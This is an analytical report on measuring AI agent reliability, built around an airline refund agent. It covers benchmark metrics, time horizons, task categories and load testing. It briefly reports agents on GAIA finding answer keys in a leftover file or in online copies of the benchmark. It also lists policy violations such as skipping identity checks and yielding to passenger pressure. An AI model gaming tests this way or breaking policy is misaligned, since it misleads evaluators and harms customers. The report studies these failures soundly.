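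The researchers use two standard distance measures to compare the paths that runs take. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Agents choose much the same actions in each run but are less consistent in the order. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores 0.883 for action frequency and 0.815 for action order. The variation in order complicates an auditor's work even when the result is right.

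The resource score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean, averaged over the kinds of resource. GPT-5.5's score of 0.84 on τ-bench means its resource use typically varies by about 17% between runs of the same task. Its score of 0.61 on GAIA means a variation of about 49%, so a budget for open-ended research would need much more slack than one for refunds.

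Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

### Robustness

For each kind of change, the robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions, A₁, divided by the rate under normal conditions, A₀, with a cap at 1:

R = min(A₁/A₀, 1)

Robustness here is a ratio of success rates, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%. Yet the first agent fails eight more requests in every hundred, and the second only two more. The ratio therefore makes weak agents look robust. On τ-bench, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's robustness is 0.98, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97.

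The cap hides improvements. An agent that rises from 60% to 66% when the request is clearer scores 1, the same as an agent that doesn't change. It also biases noisy results downward. Suppose tool faults have no effect on an agent. By chance, the measured ratio will be above 1 in about half of all tests and below 1 in the other half, but the cap removes only the errors above 1. If the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.07, the capped score is 0.97 on average, and the agent seems to lose 3% of its successes to faults that did it no harm. (The shortfall is about 0.4 times the standard deviation.)

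The airline would do better to report both success rates, the difference between them, and the uncertainty in that difference. It should also compare the rates task by task, because losses on some tasks can cancel out gains on others in the average.

Most agents scored near the maximum for handling faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 scored 0.95 or more. The other, identifiable as GPT-5.2 from its figures on the two benchmarks, scored 0.62. These results are less impressive than they look, because the test shielded the agents from most of the faults. According to Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. With faults on 20% of calls, only about 2.1% of calls return an error to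 the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no error in about 65% of its runs.

Scores for rewording varied far more, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but struggle when a task is reworded. The test design may explain part of the contrast, since the rewording test changes the wording in every run, but many runs in the fault test contain no visible fault.

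On τ-bench, most of the recent models coped well with rewording. The researchers attribute this to customer-service requests having only a few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On GAIA, they say, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different web search, and the error grows from there. Small samples limit what the τ-bench scores can show, though. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a rewording score of 0.872, which is consistent with 41 successes on reworded requests and 47 on the originals, out of 78 runs each, a difference that could be due to chance.

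### Confidence

If an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong, the airline can have staff check those cases and leave the rest alone. To measure calibration, testers sort the N runs into bins by stated confidence and calculate

1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of runs in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of them that succeeded and c̄_b is their average stated confidence. The sum is known as the expected calibration error.

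If every successful run is paired with every failed run, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence. Statisticians call this the AUROC, and chance gives 0.5. A tie should count as half a pair, but the paper's formula counts it as zero. Anyone who copies the formula would therefore give an agent that always states the same confidence a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

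The Brier score, as the study uses it, is

1 − (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence stated in run i, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It rewards both calibration and discrimination. In this invented example, three agents each succeed on 80% of refund requests:

| Confidence the agent states | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
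| 100% every time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The agent in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which refunds to check. Staff could catch every mistake made by the agent in the last row by checking all refunds where its confidence is below 50%, even though its calibration is worse.

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA, with a success rate of 79.2%, has the lowest discrimination score of the 15 (0.57), while GPT-5.2, with a success rate of 33.2%, ties for the highest (0.80). Even on τ-bench, the researchers' plots show that most agents would gain nothing by setting aside the runs they were least confident about.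 Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would benefit, and only modestly.

Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher success rates. An agent that always claims to be certain has a calibration score equal to its success rate, as in the second row of the table, and its Brier score is the same. Both scores would therefore rise as the agent became more capable, even if it got no better at judging itself. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the calibration score on τ-bench rose from 0.728 to 0.890 while the success rate rose from 60.3% to 79.5%. If both models were overconfident throughout, as the researchers say agents are on this benchmark, their average stated confidence was about 87% and 90%, so GPT-5.5 was about as confident as GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often.

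The same pattern appears across the 13 agents in an earlier edition of the τ-bench results, on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the verified tasks. Every agent's predictability score is within 11 points of its success rate, which undercuts the claim that the metrics are independent of accuracy. Of the three confidence metrics, discrimination depends least on the success rate, and it is also the one the airline needs to decide what to check.

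The researchers relied on the agents' own ratings because commercial interfaces often hide the model's internal probabilities, and a separate judge adds cost and delay. However, they asked for the rating after the task was over, when a refund agent would already have paid out the money. The airline would have to ask for the rating before the agent uses the payment tool, and then test whether ratings given at that point are reliable.

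### Severity

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity

A run's severity is set by its worst violation, weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. For τ-bench, violations include changing bookings without authorization, getting amounts of money wrong, skipping identity checks, giving in to pressure to ignore the policy, and exposing personal data. A run can break a rule and still succeed, for example if the agent skips the identity check and the caller turns out to be the real passenger.

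Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate constraint that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores are. They do this because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an average. Reading the overall score alone is therefore dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.70 for reliability on τ-bench even though it broke a rule in 64% of cases.

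The same argument applies to the safety score, which is also an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs. The weights make this worse, because deleting a database counts only four times as much as a trivial mistake. An airline should count the violations at each level of severity and set a separate limit for each.

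Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was an incorrect amount of money, such as a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, with violations in 6.4% of cases and an average severity of 0.6. GPT-5.2 broke rules slightly less often, in 5.1% of cases, with an average severity of 0.625. An average above 0.5 requires at least one violation with the top weight, so the judge rated at least one violation by each model as highly severe. A single such violation in 78 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%, and an airline with thousands of refunds a month would want a much narrower range before it let the agent pay them. The severity ratings are also uncertain because they come from GPT-4o, which the researchers list as a limitation.

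"Safety" here means only that an agent does limited harm while it tries to do its job. The study leaves out adversarial attacks. The rule about giving in to pressure comes closest, since it covers passengers who plead, threaten to complain or falsely claim authority, but the study did not search for the most effective ways to manipulate an agent. A high score for robustness or safety is therefore no evidence that an agent would resist instructions hidden in an attachment.

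### Reliability over 24 months

The researchers mainly conclude that 24 months of progress in capability produced only small gains in reliability. On τ-bench, the success rate rose from 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while the overall reliability score rose from 0.70 to 0.89. The gains on GAIA were smaller, and researchers at Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable there than the models they replaced.

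How small the reliability gains look depends on the scale. On τ-bench, the gap between reliability and a perfect score shrank by nearly two-thirds, from 0.30 to 0.11, while the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, so reliability lagged only slightly behind success rate. The lag is larger on GAIA, where Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a success rate of 62.8% and a reliability of 0.79. GPT-5.5's failure rate is less than half that of the least accurate agent, but its gap from perfect reliability is only a third smaller. The best agent on GAIA reaches a reliability of 0.85, so the lag varies between models.

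Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain in the overall score between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. It rose from 0.38 to 0.84, while consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and robustness stayed the same. This supports the researchers' view that consistency has improved little. Because predictability largely follows the success rate on this benchmark, the overall score is a poor way to track reliability separately from capability, and anyone using these metrics should look at the three parts individually.

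Rabanser and colleagues admit that a straight line through their earlier scores would reach perfect reliability in only three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They didn't test that prediction.

GAIA's three difficulty levels come closest to a conditional profile. Level 1 questions take one or two steps, level 2 three to five, and level 3 six or more. Success rates fell with difficulty for every model, and the gap between strong and weak models was widest at level 3. Consistency mostly rose or fell steadily from level 1 to level 3, depending on the model, although it might be expected to be lowest at level 2, where an agent's chances of success are closest to even. Some models were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they reliably failed them.

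Costs became less predictable on harder questions for most models. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on these questions, apparently reflecting more effort. Calibration and discrimination got slightly worse. Robustness to faults and format changes had no clear relationship with difficulty. However, few faults reached the agents, so it would be risky for the airline to test for faults only on easy requests and assume the results apply to hard ones.

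### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Reviewers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Some had wrong answer keys, some required the agent to break the airline's policy, and some asked for flights on dates that had already passed. An earlier edition of the dashboard reports results with and without these tasks. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, the model succeeds in 51.6% of runs and has a calibration score of 0.676. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which excludes them, the same model succeeds in 67.7% of runs and has a calibration score of 0.810. It succeeds in only 34% of runs on the removed tasks.

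Calibration improved because wrong answer keys had made the agent look overconfident when it solved a task correctly and said it was confident. Its discrimination score also rose, from 0.623 to 0.747. Across the agents, predictability and safety improved almost everywhere, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. An agent that gives the right answer to a faulty task every time is marked wrong every time, so it appears perfectly consistent. High consistency with a success rate of zero is therefore a good reason to check the answer key.

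Agents running GAIA could sometimes find the correct answers in a file the harness left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The harness also lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. Princeton University fixed the harness and blocked the common copies before the final version. Such flaws distort measured consistency as well as the success rate, because an agent will seem consistent if it looks up the answers or if it fails the same way every time because it can't open a spreadsheet.

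### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent needs no reliability profile by arguing that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks. In their essay, they argue that reliability stops being an issue for autonomous work in high-stakes settings only at success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent handling 10,000 requests a month would fail about ten times a month at the lower rate and about once every ten months at the higher rate.

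The objection is partly right even well below those levels. Whatever the mix of tasks, an agent with an overall success rate A must have a true outcome consistency of at least (2A − 1)², which is 0.81 at a success rate of 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The consistency score therefore adds less information as the success rate approaches 100%. A high success rate doesn't limit severity in the same way, because an agent that fails 1% of the time can do trivial or ruinous damage when it fails, and can break rules in runs that succeed.

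The reply about harder benchmarks is also weaker for an airline, because its refund requests don't get harder each year. An agent could reach 99.9% on simple refunds long before it reaches that level on GAIA's successors. But on ShellBench's everyday tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 was still well below its pass rate.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that varies its approach may get past obstacles that stop a more rigid one. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that conflict with their aims. The objection applies mainly to the two metrics that compare actions. Outcome consistency compares only successes and failures, so a tool that produces a different good idea every time would score 1. The airline's agent can reach a correct refund in different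 ways unless the rules require a certain order, such as checking identity before opening the booking.

Scores with different weights aren't comparable, and a vendor could choose the weights that favor its product. The researchers guarded against this by settling on their list of metrics before they ran their experiments.

Reliability engineers might object to this use of "reliability", which in their field means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive, or under what conditions it will work. They offer their metrics as a practical substitute for now. This seems right for a general assistant that might receive any request. An airline's refund agent has a narrower job.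 The pass rule defines failure, the ticket archive shows which requests arrive, and each cell of the profile states the conditions. The airline can therefore estimate reliability in the engineers' sense within a cell, provided the requests in it are similar enough to share a success rate.

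## Dividing the tasks into categories

The airline could sort requests by type, such as refunds and cancellations. It could also sort them by the skill they need, how long a person takes to handle them, or how much a mistake would cost, or it could use a program to find clusters in their text. Each way of dividing the requests produces a different profile of the same agent.

### Tests for a usable division

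As with any condition, staff or software must be able to assign the category before the run starts. Two people who sort the same requests separately should also agree on most of them.

Raw agreement can mislead when one category is much larger than the other. Suppose two employees each label 85% of requests routine and 15% hard, and they agree on 90% of the requests. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is (90 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5) = 0.61. Each employee labels as routine a third of the requests that the other labels hard, so the success rate for hard requests depends on who labeled them.

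Each category needs enough tasks, because repeating the same tasks can't make up for having too few. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a widely followed set of software tasks had only 14 in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' scores. One more success among 14 tasks raises the success rate by about 7 percentage points. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning work, so a low success rate could have come from either their length or their subject.

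The categories should also differ in reliability. To check this, testers can calculate each category's success rate on some of the tasks and use it to predict the results on the rest. If the predictions are no better than those from the overall success rate, the division isn't separating easy tasks from hard ones.

Finally, a division should affect some decision. If the airline would let the agent change both seats and meals regardless of small differences in reliability between the two tasks, calculating separate rates only leaves less data for each rate.

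### Failure categories

Developers often publish a table of failures, which is easy to mistake for a division of tasks. Scale's *Actions, Not Words* (2025) contains a typical one, although the models in it are now old. It introduced MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 1,000 requests that each need three to six tool calls, with irrelevant tools mixed in among the useful ones. GPT-5 did best of the 11 models, passing 44.5% of the requests. Scale sorted the failures as follows:

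| What went wrong | Lowest share for any model | Highest share for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tools | 34% | 52% |
| Understanding the task | 23% | 38% |
| Quality of the answer | 3% | 8% |
| Logic | 1% | 2% |

In Scale's heading, these figures are shares of all tasks, but in the text the tool-usage figure is a share of failures. The heading can't be right for GPT-5, because the model failed only 55.5% of the tasks and even the lowest figures in the four rows add up to 61%.

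A developer can use such a table to decide what to fix. Many of the tool failures came from choosing a plausible but wrong tool, entering a date or unit incorrectly, or giving up after a single error. The airline can't use the table to decide which requests to give the agent, because nobody knows in advance which runs will end in a tool failure.

The table can still suggest conditions to test. Scale found that models confused similar tools, such as web search and local search. The airline knows in advance how many similar tools its agent will have for a request, so it can compare success rates with few and with many. Testers can also tell before a run whether a task requires the agent to combine tools from different servers, as about 65% of the MCP-Atlas tasks did.

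### Domain and occupation

Domain is usually the easiest category to assign. The passenger picks it on the contact form, and a company's departments already reflect it. It predicts reliability well when the work inside each domain is fairly uniform.

OpenAI's internal figures show that its agents' completion rates vary widely by type of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that between August and October 2026 its agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, all without human intervention. For narrower activities, the figures range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

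These figures also show that broad domains can hide differences in performance. Agents did considerably worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them, but a single "training runs" category would combine the two. An airline's "refunds" category could similarly combine refunds for cancelled flights, where the rules are simple, with refunds for partly used tickets bought through an agency.

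Occupational tests can show even larger gaps. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. The test covers eleven fields, and agents have up to eight hours for each task in a simulated workplace. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law.

A company could reasonably decide on that evidence not to give such work to an agent. But the result doesn't show that the difficulty comes from finance itself. In one finance task, the agent has to find the relevant facts about a private equity deal in roughly 2,000 files. An agent that fails at this might still handle an invoice dispute with three documents. If all the finance tasks in a test are long searches, testers can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the search.

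Vendors' safety filters also lowered some models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A low score in one of these fields can therefore result from refusals rather than inability, and it may change when the vendor adjusts the filter.

### Human completion time

Testers could divide tasks by difficulty, but defining difficulty by how often the agent fails would be circular. They can instead use the time a person needs to complete the task, which doesn't depend on the agent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used this measure to define the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Human completion time measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works.

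According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the data for 228 tasks. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

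METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human completion time, and α reflects the agent's ability. The log-odds of success fall by β each time the task doubles in length.

Since the curve has only two unknown numbers, two horizons determine all of it. At the 50% horizon, h₅₀, the odds of success are 1 to 1. At the 80% horizon, h₈₀, they are 4 to 1. Solving for α and β gives

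p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h₅₀)^k), where k = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀ / h₈₀)

METR's estimates for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These give k = 0.81 and the following curve:

| Human completion time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
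| 8 hours | 26% |

An agent with a horizon of more than two hours would still fail about 6% of five-minute tasks. If the curve held for even shorter tasks, the agent's 99% horizon would be half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

#### The longest horizons

Estimates for newer models are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

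The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 were at least 16 hours at 50% and about 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, although Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure as 4 hours. When METR added the model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A lower bound on the 50% horizon isn't enough to recover the curve. If the true value was 16 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. If it was 40 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. In theory, then, an agent with a longer 50% horizon can be less reliable on short tasks. The 80% horizon is the better figure to check first when high reliability matters.

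*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because this is a single horizon, it doesn't show how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer.

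#### Where human time predicts poorly

Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have had the same result every time, but 83% did. A category such as "two-hour tasks" is therefore mostly a mixture of tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't.

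Task length also affects difficulty less in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The correction matters mainly for models of intermediate ability. For the strongest models, the different fits are nearly the same.

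Most requests to an airline probably take its staff between 2 and 30 minutes. If customer service resembles software in this respect, the airline would learn little by separating 5-minute requests from 20-minute ones.

An agent's work may not resemble software development. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon analysis to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew similarly across domains but differed greatly in length, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, on video understanding and on a broad range of jobs, in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success.

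Models also have trouble with tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a program can check the answer, so a task with a checkable answer may be easier for a model than a task of the same length without one.

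OpenAI's figures for its own research can be used to roughly estimate horizons on real work. TechRadar reports success rates of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each rate is placed at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam raises OpenAI's figures to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and also arrives at an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam's estimate for Google is about nine minutes.

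Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate these 80% horizons by factors of 33 and 41. Some of this gap arises because the benchmark measures a task's length by how long it takes METR's contractors, who start without knowing the project. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, so the same task can count as two hours on the benchmark and twelve minutes inside a company. An airline that wants to divide requests by length should use its own staff's handling times, and it should check that they predict the agent's success before relying on them.

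### Skills and demands

Two passenger requests of equal length may demand different skills, such as calculating a fare difference or deciding which of two conflicting rules applies. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates a question on 18 such demands, each from 0 to 5 or more.

Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and its volume, which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

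The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people also rated a sample. Their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales, on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. They then settled on consensus ratings, which correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.75 and 0.94.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, among questions that don't rate higher on any other scale. This resembles a 50% time horizon for each demand. Unlike an average score, it doesn't depend on the mix of questions. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answered 62% of one set correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would cut its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

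To predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, the researchers trained a small statistical model on the ratings. They compared it with two methods that used the text of the question directly. The table shows discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Source of the test questions | Demand ratings | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
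| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings had little or no advantage on familiar tasks, but their predictions stayed much more accurate on new ones. New tasks are the harder test, and they are closer to what an airline faces when it starts accepting a new kind of request. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set, so a company could probably use just a handful.

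On new benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think the ratings had too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail. That problem is probably more serious for the models of late 2026.

All 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, and they answered text questions without acting as agents. The scales don't cover choosing between tools or recovering from a failed call. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same set of rated questions to study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but an airline needs a different extension.

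It may also be hard to tell from the text of a request how demanding the task will be for an agent. A one-sentence refund request can involve three linked bookings and a voucher. The airline's harness could look up the booking and then rate the request, while there is still time to pass the case to a person.

### Consequence of error

The size of a refund may barely help the airline predict whether the agent will handle it correctly, since a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund can involve the same steps. Size still matters when the airline decides which refunds the agent may issue on its own.

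The same success rate can be good enough for small refunds and far too low for large ones. Suppose a wrong refund loses its full amount, and a staff check costs $5 and catches every error. The check is worth its cost if the agent fails on more than 12.5% of $40 refunds, or on more than 0.125% of $4,000 refunds.

Staff can usually assign this category easily from the amount and whether they could reverse the action. But the harm from an error depends on what the agent does, which may be worse than what the passenger asked for. An agent that can cancel bookings could cancel the wrong one while handling a $40 request. The airline should therefore label requests by the most harmful action that the agent's permissions allow during the run.

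The consequences of an error are a poor predictor of whether the agent will succeed, so the airline needs to divide tasks in another way as well. It could estimate success rates by type of refund and then set a stricter requirement for large refunds.

### Categories found in the data

All the divisions so far depend on someone thinking of them in advance. *EvalTree* (2025) derives categories from the tasks themselves. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each task requires. Another model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A program then uses these numbers to group the tasks into clusters and subclusters, and a language model names each group from the descriptions of its members. The result is a tree, with the whole benchmark at the top and single tasks at the bottom. Testers calculate the success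 rate at every branch and look for branches where it is low.

For an airline's requests, this might produce a category such as partly used tickets bought with vouchers, which doesn't appear on any contact form. Such a category can pass the tests for a usable division because software can place a new request in the tree before the run. The airline would still need to check that people recognize the category from its name and that it still appears when the program groups the tasks slightly differently.

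The larger danger is that when a tree has many branches to search, some will look weak by chance. Suppose a hypothetical agent succeeds on 80% of requests in each of 20 categories, and the airline tests it once on 20 requests per category. On average, the lowest category score will be about 62%, even though the agent is equally reliable in every category. In 84% of such tests, at least one category will score 65% or less.

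The remedy is to search for weak categories in one half of the tasks, measure them on the other half, and report only that second measurement in the profile. If the airline in the example tests another 20 requests from the category that came out lowest, the success rate on them will average 80%. A category that really is weak will still score low, although usually not quite as low as in the half used to find it.

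The airline has to split the tasks, not the runs. If a category happens to contain several unusually hard requests, new runs of those requests will fail too and appear to confirm the weakness. Near-copies of a task should also stay on the same side of the split. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves, they kept each of METR's 79 families of related tasks together.

The airline can safely build the tree from the text of all the tasks, because the text doesn't include which runs succeeded. But if it tries several divisions and keeps the one with the largest gaps, it has used the results to choose, so it needs fresh tasks to measure those gaps. Twenty requests give only a rough estimate, so once a category looks weak in both halves, the airline should write more tasks of that kind before it sets a limit on them.

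## Testing under load and with failing tools

An airline's agent may receive the same refund request under different loads. A passenger may make the request in a first message or two hours into a conversation, and the payment service may respond immediately or time out. The airline should test each kind of load separately because the remedies differ.

| Kind of load | Examples | Possible remedies |
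|---|---|---|
| Context, the text the model has in front of it | Long conversation, irrelevant documents, many tools, results of earlier steps | Start a new conversation, offer fewer tools |
| Infrastructure | Timeouts, rate limits, damaged responses, too little memory, busy servers | Retry, wait, add capacity |
| Pressure in the situation | Deadlines, cost targets, orders to finish whatever happens | Change the instructions, block the forbidden action |

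### Raising one load at a time

To measure the effect of a load, testers run the same tasks at several levels of one kind of load, starting from none, and keep the model, harness and pass rule fixed. In an invented example, an airline tests its agent on 100 refund requests, running each one with four different amounts of earlier conversation. It requires a success rate of at least 90%.

| Earlier conversation (tokens) | Success rate | Succeeded only without it | Succeeded only with it |
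|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | | |
| 10,000 | 93% | 4 | 3 |
| 50,000 | 88% | 8 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 79% | 17 | 2 |

The last two columns compare the results request by request. If b of n requests succeed only without the load and c only with it, the drop in the success rate is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

At 50,000 tokens, the drop is 6 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Using two separate sets of 100 requests would have raised the standard error to 4.0, because differences between the sets would have added variation. McNemar's test treats each request whose outcome changed as a coin flip. By that test, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 2 less than 0.1% of the time.

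The airline should report the whole curve, because reporting only a 15-point loss under load would hide that nearly all the loss comes after 10,000 tokens. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line between the middle two levels crosses 90% at about 26,000 tokens. That estimate is rough, because even the 93% at 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 2.6 points. The airline should test more requests near 26,000 tokens before it sets a limit.

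A load test cannot detect a drop in performance if the agent already fails every task without the load. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, added irrelevant text to difficult questions, and two small models scored 0% with or without it. Testers should therefore include tasks that the agent often passes without the load.

Evaluators should also alternate between load levels. Otherwise, a temporary slowdown at the model provider could be mistaken for an effect of load. Running the no-load level twice also helps, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs of a benchmark can differ by several points.

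### More steps or more text

Longer tasks usually involve both more steps and more text, so testers can't easily tell which one causes the failures. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate the two with nine models and 10,664 runs. Programs generated the tasks and checked the answers. In three of the four task families, the model receives a series of operations and reports the result, by keeping account balances, following a variable through reassignments or editing a short string. The fourth family, ToolQA, is the only one in which an agent chooses its own actions. It has to follow a hidden chain to a target, and each tool call reveals only the next link.

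If every step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. Mittal compared this curve with a straight line and with a threshold curve, in which success holds steady and then collapses. The r^H curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family.

The law implies that doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, which anyone can check against the ToolQA results:

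| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published rates are consistent with 15 runs per figure, so single values are imprecise, but Qwen's fall to 13% and GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% to 20% are far too steep for the law to explain. On the task most like an agent's work, the better models' success rates dropped sharply beyond a certain length. Extrapolating from short tasks would have missed this drop, so the airline needs to test at the lengths it expects in use. It should also check whether the harness limits the number of turns, which would produce the same pattern. Because the models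 are old, the collapse at 16 steps is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

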